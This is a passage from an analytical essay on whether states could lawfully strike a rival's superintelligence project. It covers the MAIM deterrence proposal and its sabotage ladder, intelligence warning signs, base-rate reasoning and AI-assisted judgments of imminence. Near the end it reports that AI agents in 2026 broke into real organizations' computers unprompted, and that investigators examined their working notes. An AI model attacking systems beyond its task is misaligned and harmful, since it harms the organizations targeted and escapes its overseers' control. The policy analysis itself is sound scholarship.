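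The frightened government could answer that a dominant state might never need to attack. Its rivals would know that they could not resist, so they would give way on trade, territory and perhaps their form of government, and lose their independence. This is a serious harm, and waiting for visible preparations would not prevent it. But the argument weakens the government's legal claim, because self-defense under Article 51 responds to an armed attack. If the dominant state would not need to attack, the government cannot say that an attack is imminent.

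Fear of a rival's growing power does not always lead to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, though these two cases don't show that it would hold back again.

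### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His coauthors are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The three argue that the temptation to strike could be made into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first.

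According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a rival's race to superintelligence threatens other states however it ends. A rival that loses control of the system endangers everyone, while one that keeps control may gain a "strategic monopoly", the power to neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons and decide those countries' fate. They distinguish this from a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which AI-enabled cyberweapons or drones let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence survives. They expect powerful states to disable a threatening project before it is finished, and they give an example of an escalation ladder for doing so.

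| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' workplace messages and breaking into their personal devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, quietly degrading training runs, or making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or the power plants that supply them |
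| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, or threats against targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realize that someone had sabotaged one. They add that burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that saboteurs could interfere during construction.

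"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default situation, and that a state should expect sabotage if any rival believes that state's AI project poses an unacceptable risk. That may be right as a prediction, but as a rule it would be far looser than even the Bethlehem Principles, which require a reasonable and objective basis for thinking that an attack is coming. Under MAIM, a rival's belief is enough to trigger sabotage, and the belief need not concern an attack.

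To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what each step of the ladder means and build large data centers far from cities. States could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody destroys a data center that only runs consumer services. AI systems might eventually carry out some of these inspections and report only whether a facility was complying, so that human inspectors would not see its secrets.

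### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. They were responding to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who had called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the bid for dominance, and describe the threat of sabotage as self-defense that preserves some balance of power.

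Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Their claim is therefore mainly about what norms should become. Existing law doesn't treat a research program as an armed attack, and a threat to bomb one could itself violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

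The claim is stronger as a moral argument. A government that openly set out to subjugate other countries would be doing something wrong before it attacked them, and on McMahan's view that wrong could make it liable to force. But we can't call a project a "bid" for dominance without knowing what its backers want. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate AI research, and they quote Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. Companies regularly seek durable advantages over competitors, though, and the quotation doesn't show that Anthropic or the American government plans to rule anyone.

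One American proposal shows how easily readers can infer a purpose. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says the program would be dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, describe the project's stated goal as gaining a strategic monopoly. Chinese officials can read the proposal the same way these American writers did.

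### Intelligence recursion as a red line

MAIM might avoid the problem of intention by basing sabotage on a rival's activity instead of its purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They write that if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without human researchers, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They think a recursion is the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead of the others, and also a plausible way for that state to lose control of what it creates.

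The danger of losing control doesn't depend on the developer being hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the developer's allies would have reason to object. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the decision to start a recursion with the decision to test the first atomic bomb. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. If other states applied Compton's limit to a recursion, almost any uncertainty about control would exceed it. They could then object that the project was reckless without having to prove that its owners planned an attack. Whether recklessness can justify force is a separate question, and under the expected-harm rule, very small probabilities quickly come to justify very large strikes.

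David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond after seeing it start. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

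Moving the line earlier creates a problem that the reply does not address. Before AI research becomes fully autonomous, people and AI systems do it together, and companies pursue this joint work for ordinary commercial reasons. A state that struck at this stage would be attacking work that might never become recursive. If it waited for full autonomy, it would need to recognize the change from outside, and AI research is hard to observe.

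Hendrycks and Khoja don't think red lines have to be precise. They observe that American generals have left it unclear which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Ambiguity may help a state deter others, but an ambiguous red line is harder to defend as a standard for using force, because the target may not know it has done anything to provoke an attack. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes threats that enforce well-defined safety and security standards from a preemptive strike, and he thinks the lack of such standards is part of what makes a strike a risk. If rivals had accepted a red line in advance, the target would at least have fair warning.

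### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND critics, argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The essay also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a saboteur needs to disable only the most dangerous project and may be able to do so by cyberattack. The doubt about justifying a war would remain even if sabotage were easy.

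Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives its target little reason to stop. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its own program loses it, which is roughly what would happen if a rival sabotaged it. If sabotage had a 70 percent chance of succeeding, a state that carried on would still have a 30 percent chance of finishing its system, while a state that gave in would have none. Unless carrying on brings some further penalty, the state may as well try. Abecassis makes a similar argument about states that are determined to race.

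Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every program. The threat might push a state to use less risky methods and to spend research money on protection. They also doubt that a state would keep racing whatever the consequences if it expected its rivals to go on escalating. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is a more modest claim than the original paper's, that would-be monopolists "must assume" rivals will stop them.

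Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubt that governments have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a racing rival. The reply is that this takes little foresight, because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it. This is plausible for the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but the attacking state's leaders would have to decide to bomb a nuclear power.

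Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work, including reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project in advance, so sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program and call both "preemption". Under the usual distinction, both are preventive, because neither requires an attack to be imminent. Anonymous sabotage would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to report self-defense under Article 51.

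The remaining criticism concerns mistakes. Jason Ross Arnold warns that outsiders cannot observe AI development well and that sudden advances might surprise them, and Rehman and colleagues fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but argue that the race for superintelligence would produce them with or without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They think agreed red lines and inspections would make such a war less likely.

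MAIM probably didn't create the problem, but a government's doctrine can still make it worse by encouraging officials to act on evidence they would otherwise have considered too thin. A state still needs good evidence to show that a threat is imminent, regardless of why the available evidence is poor.

### Whether AI would end nuclear deterrence

The case for treating AI dominance as a threat to survival depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still deter the dominant state. If a state with inferior AI can still destroy its rival's cities, the rival cannot safely invade it or force it to surrender. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this.

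Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of that of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its much larger arsenal, has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country vastly richer, that wealth would not let it conquer a nuclear-armed adversary.

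A state could escape this situation only by destroying nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building an almost perfect defense against them. Fearon raises difficulties with a first strike, and he also points out that missile defenses don't stop bombs that arrive by other means. A state that had lost confidence in its missiles might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hide them near the rival's ports. Worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. New weapons would also take time to matter, since even a brilliant design needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by organizations that disagree.

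In the two-period example, nuclear weapons make waiting more attractive in two ways. They limit what the rising state can take tomorrow, so p2 may stay well below 1 when a country's survival is at stake. They also make fighting today more destructive. Fearon says that the prospect of one state getting AGI first doesn't justify preemptive attacks.

He acknowledges most of the limits of his argument. He grants that AGI might weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapt, and that the arms race to restore them could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which would cause problems well beyond nuclear strategy. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that might themselves threaten security. It is unclear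 how a nuclear arsenal would deter a runaway AI system the way it can deter a government from invading.

Fearon is also skeptical of arguments that give superintelligence any power the laws of physics allow. If anything is possible, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot, by hypothesis, conceive of. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung respond in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a danger may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

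This reply is a fair reason to take precautions. But a state that wants to use force has to explain how the attack it fears could succeed, and "we cannot imagine it" is a weak answer when the strike would risk a nuclear war. Fearon may be wrong about what superintelligence could do, but even then the state would still lack evidence that a particular rival had reached that capability or meant to use it.

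### How likely a preventive attack is

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied what might lead a government to attack a rival over AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects
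- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- whether the government thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable

The first three correspond roughly to p2, strike effectiveness and c. The fourth reintroduces the rival's intentions, because a government that expects to get along with a stronger neighbor has less reason to fight it. But it reflects what the government believes about the rival, and that belief might be wrong.

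Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find a preventive attack more likely if a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent someone else's. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, which are informed judgments based on three scenarios, not measured frequencies.

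The finding about monopolies is surprising in light of MAIM, in which weaker states restrain the leader. It arises perhaps because a state with AGI would have seen its value firsthand and may have better means of attack. That state would also be the declining one in the commitment problem, since its advantage would shrink as others caught up. If so, the state most tempted to call a rival's program an imminent threat might already be the most powerful, and other governments would have good reason to suspect that it was protecting its lead.

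The risk of attack also depends on what leaders believe about the technology. According to the passage in Import AI, it is highest when they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state's lead will last. Similarly, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive American response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Officials would normally use those procedures to question a claim that a threat was imminent. The exercises are limited evidence of what leaders would do, however, because participants know that nobody will die.

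Import AI argues that explaining the potential of powerful AI to policymakers may help them prepare, but may also make them more willing to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) recommend reducing the danger another way, by making the United States more resilient whatever course AGI takes. In the example, resilience would lower p2 without requiring anyone to stop the rival's program.

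Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war will happen. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop a rival's program. Rendall and his coauthors think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. A race could also start a war indirectly by raising tension over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place.

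Their assessment of China further weakens the case for early force. They find it far from clear that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Some of those people work in the technology industry and benefit from fear of China. If the best public evidence does not show that China is racing, it can hardly show that Chinese dominance is imminent, although China might have a program that outsiders can't see.

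### The CNAS report and the Chinese response

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which raises the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centers. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the paper. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China, but he does not predict when it will arrive.

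Much of what Stokes concludes would count against a strike. He argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. He says AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. His nine recommendations include new diplomatic channels with China and a better way to track progress toward AGI. The recommendation closest to the use of force is that the government hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends that the government prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first.

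Press accounts quoted more alarming passages. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* (2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but also that physical attacks would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg, in *Съветник на Обама* ("Adviser to Obama"), reports his view that cyber sabotage might not provoke major retaliation, but that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. Describing an option in these terms is different from recommending it, but the Dir.bg headline has him calling on the United States to bomb Chinese data centers if it loses the AI race.

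At an online event the following week, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what evidence would justify extreme measures against China's program. This remark bears most directly on imminence, because if the agencies still have to work that out, there is no accepted standard for deciding when a rival's AI program has become dangerous enough to attack.

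William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha used a similar phrase in its headline, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), and presented the report as a proposal to attack civilian infrastructure over a technology that does not yet exist.

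Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* (2026) went further and called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's publishing group, but its commentary is not a government statement. The article warned that if any country's supercomputers or power grids can be labeled a strategic threat, the global digital order will collapse. This is essentially McMahan's point that anyone who defends preventive war must accept that every other country may use the same rule. Under that rule, American data centers would qualify as targets at least as easily as Chinese ones.

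Global Times also stressed CNAS's close ties to the US government, noting that its founders included Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy at the White House. It took Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had always wanted to influence policy, but he was comparing AI with the way an earlier generation of officials had learned about nuclear weapons. A think tank report is weak evidence of what a government intends, but it is public and mentions missiles and bombs, while analysts can tell very little about a data center's purpose by observing it. If the Pentagon followed Stokes's advice and began selecting targets, Chinese intelligence might find out. Governments make many contingency plans they never use, but a list of Chinese data centers to bomb would be better evidence of a planned attack than anything American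 analysts could see at those data centers.

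## What warning signs can show, and how often they would mislead

Stokes wanted American agencies to work out what evidence would justify extreme measures against China's AI program. A government can already collect several kinds of evidence about a rival's AI project without the rival's cooperation. Most of it concerns how capable the project is or soon will be. Some helps with estimating dates, and very little reveals what the rival intends to do.

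| Sign | What it mainly bears on | How a rival could hide it | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction and power use | Capability, and roughly when it will be available | Use many small sites, or generate power on site | Demand for ordinary cloud services |
| Chip purchases | Capability | Buy through intermediaries, or rent chips abroad | Stockpiling in case supplies are cut off |
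| Staffing | Capability, sometimes timing | Give secret work an ordinary job title | Companies competing for talent |
| Published models | Capability at some earlier date | Keep the best system private | A product launch |
| Intercepted plans | Intention and timing | Tell very few people, or plant false documents | Contingency planning |
| Signs of an intelligence recursion | Capability and timing | Keep the work inside the developer's own network | Researchers using ordinary AI tools |

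### Buildings, power and chips

The largest data centers are hard to hide because their cooling equipment sets them apart from other big buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Satellites might miss smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings and would have to be picked out from far more of them. The paper studies how to enforce a treaty whose members would declare most of their chips, but a government watching a rival today would get no such declaration.

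Sales records show who owns AI chips better than they show where the chips are. The research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence service could probably do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Half a million would fill 50 sites of 10,000 chips each, and sites of that size are near the limit of what satellites can find. Chips could be hidden on that scale, but these figures are not evidence that anyone is hiding them.

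Power use has similar limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which should be visible on a power grid. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might run a cluster of that size without using the grid. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same computation would need only about a quarter of the power. To keep finding equally capable projects, a government would have to keep lowering the power use it treated as suspicious, and each reduction would flag more harmless buildings.

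*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may show whether a data center is developing an AI system or running a finished one for users. That would help an inspector check a promise to stop development. But Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks external signs alone are unlikely to distinguish civilian from military computing. He adds that one country may operate a data center in another, so finding the building may not reveal who controls it.

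### People, plans and published models

A hidden data center still needs researchers, operators, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom could reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore recommends interviews and whistleblower programs. It expects whistleblowers to come forward because states would probably sign such a treaty only if worry about AI were widespread. Without a treaty, an engineer who tells a foreign government about a secret project is a spy. Few people will take that risk, and those who do may have their own reasons to exaggerate.

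Documents can mislead too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false reports that its program was behind. Companies looking for investors have reason to exaggerate their progress. Spying can also make matters worse, because a spy sent to measure a rival's progress looks just like one sent to steal its methods.

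Published models show what a developer could do when it finished them, and sometimes even that is a surprise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things. According to a report quoted in an AI Frontiers essay, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The essay concludes that governments should watch for advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data, as well as counting chips and buildings. This is sensible, but a new algorithm requires no construction, and a few researchers can keep it secret until the company releases a product, or for longer.

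### Signs of an intelligence recursion

A developer that hands its research over to AI systems might move chips from serving customers to internal work, stop publishing, and improve its products faster without hiring more people. But companies also do all of these things for commercial reasons. A company that has found a profitable technique will keep quiet about it, and one preparing a large product may shift its chips for months. This is why MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines in the MAIM deterrence proposal unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

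Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are somewhat more optimistic about the present. They think outsiders can probably see a good deal as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, although this could change. They also note that states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage only if security at AI projects is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival states to see inside. A responsible developer that improves its security therefore removes some of the evidence that might have reassured its rivals.

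### How uncertain the timing is, even from inside

People who can test AI systems directly still disagree about how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving, so outsiders trying to predict a rival's breakthrough can't assume that its developers know when it will come.

METR, an American research organization, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports different estimates for the same models after METR changed its set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

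Revisions of this size can move a predicted deadline by months. Suppose a government would consider a rival's AI dangerous once it could do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month's work, and the AI can now do 4-hour tasks. Reaching 160 hours takes a little over five doublings, or about 880 days at the older rate. If the current horizon is actually 55 percent longer and the newer rate is right, the wait is about 610 days. The revisions bring the deadline forward by nearly nine months, although the rival has done nothing. The government would also seldom be able to test the rival's unreleased model.

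Tests also become less precise when models get too good at them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by having it answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored close to the maximum the tasks allowed, so the researchers could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, their median forecast had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they had expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Progress came years earlier than they forecast, even though they had the data and a method designed for the purpose.

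Forecasts of AGI differ even more. In the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same volume, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures, finds that the current pace suggests a median of three years, but predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. A government trying to identify its last chance to act could still be given a deadline of next year or the 2050s, depending on which expert it asked.

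### How often a warning would be wrong

AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical example of a false alarm. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington starts sabotaging the program, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, American agencies miss an important new model design and do nothing while China builds superintelligence. How often each error would occur depends partly on how reliable the signs are and partly on how rare dangerous projects are.

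Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspected projects, or 2 percent, are about to become dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the rest. The sign will appear in 18 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so a project that shows it has an 18 in 116 chance, or about 16 percent, of being dangerous. Although the sign is quite good, most projects that show it are harmless because harmless projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

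Suppose a second sign is just as good as the first and independent of it. About 16 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones will show both signs, which raises the chance that a project with both is dangerous to about 62 percent. A government that struck all 26 would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Real signs are seldom so independent. Anyone building a large commercial cloud service will buy a lot of chips and use a lot of power. Suppose the second sign appears in 80 percent of the harmless projects that already show the first, and in 95 percent of the dangerous ones. About 17 dangerous projects and 78 harmless ones will show both, so the second sign raises the chance that a project is dangerous only from 16 to 18 percent. Analysts can also make signs less independent by how they interpret them. If they already believe that a rival is hiding something, as many did about Iraq in 2003,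 they may read each new report as confirmation of the last.

The starting figure matters as much as the signs, and nobody has a record of past superintelligence projects from which to calculate it.

| Share of suspected projects that are dangerous | After one sign | After two independent signs | After two signs with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 16% | 62% | 18% |
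| 10% | 50% | 90% | 54% |

Two analysts who agree about every sign could therefore still disagree about whether the danger was remote or almost certain.

Rivals can also learn which signs others are watching. If dangerous projects hid the first sign so that it appeared in only 30 percent of them, seeing it would raise the chance that a project is dangerous from 2 percent to only 6 percent. Fourteen of the 20 dangerous projects would not show it. A sign that is hard to fake, such as a very large building, stays useful longer, but it is usually evidence only of capability.

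A project can be dangerous in this example without anyone planning an attack. Suppose the owners of one in four dangerous projects intend to use them against another country, and neither sign helps to identify which. A 62 percent chance that a project is dangerous then means about a 16 percent chance of a planned attack. The other dangerous projects might still cause a catastrophe by accident, but a government claiming self-defense against its rival would be wrong in most cases about the rival's intent.

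How a government responds to a figure like 16 or 62 percent depends on the test it applies. Vergara would allow force only against a highly certain violation of rights, and 62 percent hardly seems to qualify. If "dangerous" means likely to end in catastrophe, the original 2 percent already exceeds the 1.25 percent threshold given earlier for the expected-harm rule, so under that rule the government could justify a strike before its intelligence service had seen anything unusual.

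A government may also know that its own project is harmless but fear that another country will mistake it for a threat and attack. According to AI Frontiers, this fear could push the government to attack first.

### Whether a faster race would be easier to read

Kreps considers the uncertain years before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather shorten the uncertainty, because the longer it lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate.

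Kreps wants AI development to be both faster and more transparent. Governments could track test results, computing power in use and what developers disclose about their models, without companies having to publish their code. She also hopes that AGI would make crises safer by simulating how a blockade or a sanction might play out, so that rivals could work from similar forecasts. States would keep their own systems but might agree on common methods for testing them. Kreps admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secret, and she suggests moving in small steps that each side can verify.

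Brundage expects a fast race to produce crises. He says companies used to hold models back for months before release, while outside testers now often get days or weeks. He thinks this is partly due to better procedures and partly due to competition, since developers still release models with problems they could easily have found. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as he described them in 2025, each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. A fast race also leaves governments less time to interpret what they see. Brundage notes that nuclear deterrence became stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

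Kreps's case depends on having both openness and speed, but competition tends to make that difficult. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. If it does, a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period but make it harder to tell what was happening during it. The base-rate example partly supports both writers. A shorter period would create fewer occasions for a false alarm, but analysts would have less time after each alarm to look for a second, independent sign.

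The two also differ over how much time is left. If Brundage is right that AI will do most computer work by the end of 2027, the period that worries Kreps will be short whatever anyone does. If AGI is decades away, as she assumed, states have time to build the monitoring that both want. Brundage proposes that companies account for how they use their computing power, so that inspectors could concentrate on whatever is unaccounted for, which he calls "dark compute". He points out that earlier arms control agreements took years to negotiate and needed years of research on verification.

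### Whether AI could judge imminence better than people

If people weigh warning signs badly, perhaps a machine could do it for them. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) propose letting advanced military AI systems lawfully authorize force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They mainly have in mind influence campaigns, such as propaganda that destabilizes an adversary, but at the extreme a campaign might lead a population to overthrow its government. They admit the proposal is controversial.

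A state acting in 2021 against an attack expected in 2029 can hardly claim that force is its last resort. To solve this problem, Grimal and Pollard would have the system judge necessity as of 2029. Like a chess program, it would calculate every move from the present to the attack and its aftermath. If it found that force would be the only option in 2029, and that acting sooner would probably do less harm, it could act now. Vergara thought confidence about distant events might require access to the future, which the system would in effect provide.

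Roscini (2026) replies in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (*International Law Studies*) that this treats a probability as a certainty. Chess has two players and a fixed set of moves, but countless things affect whether a state goes to war. Even if the forecast were correct, a state relying on it would still have to show that no peaceful means could prevent the attack.

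Roscini also doubts that programmers could turn the legal tests into code. Necessity and proportionality have no fixed threshold like a speed limit, because what is reasonable or excessive depends on the whole situation and on how one weighs different values. He thinks a system that reported a 90 percent likelihood of attack would at least have to give its grounds. The International Court of Justice has held that necessity in self-defense is a strict and objective requirement, and a state can hardly show that it met this requirement by pointing to a calculation nobody can inspect.

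A system that predicts attacks would also have few examples to learn from. Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and it can draw on the records of many earlier defendants. But states have launched relatively few armed attacks since 1945, under very different circumstances. No one has ever attacked with superintelligence, so a system judging that danger would have to start from a guess, with no more basis than a human analyst for choosing between 0.2 percent and 10 percent in the table.

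In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AGI could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on small events that nobody can observe, and their interactions multiply over time. An adversary can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no outside system can identify the choice before the order goes out. And like McMahan's imaginary detector, a machine could not detect an intention that leaders have not yet formed.

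AI could still help with smaller tasks. Roscini thinks it might detect incoming attacks, find peaceful options that officials had overlooked, and estimate civilian harm more accurately. States must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available, so better tools could even raise the legal standard of care they must meet. But the same tools could misclassify unusual network activity as the start of an attack, and an enemy could feed them false data. During the Cuban missile crisis, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to authorize a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding nearby, because he wasn't convinced that war had begun. Roscini wonders whether an AI system would have done the same.

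Leaving the final decision to a person may not prevent such errors. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends. They think the fluency of language models makes this worse, because officials may mistake a statistically likely answer for a considered judgment. A security consultancy and contractors working with American special forces have reportedly already tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. An official who has minutes to decide, and cannot see how the system reached its answer, may do little more than approve it.

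## What can be known about an AI system's own intentions

An official who takes advice from an AI system may also have to worry about what such systems will do on their own. In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of several real organizations that nobody had told them to attack. Investigators could study the agents in ways no intelligence service can study a foreign leader. They read what the agents had written while working, and reran some agents from the middle of an attack with a detail changed.

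### What "intention" could mean

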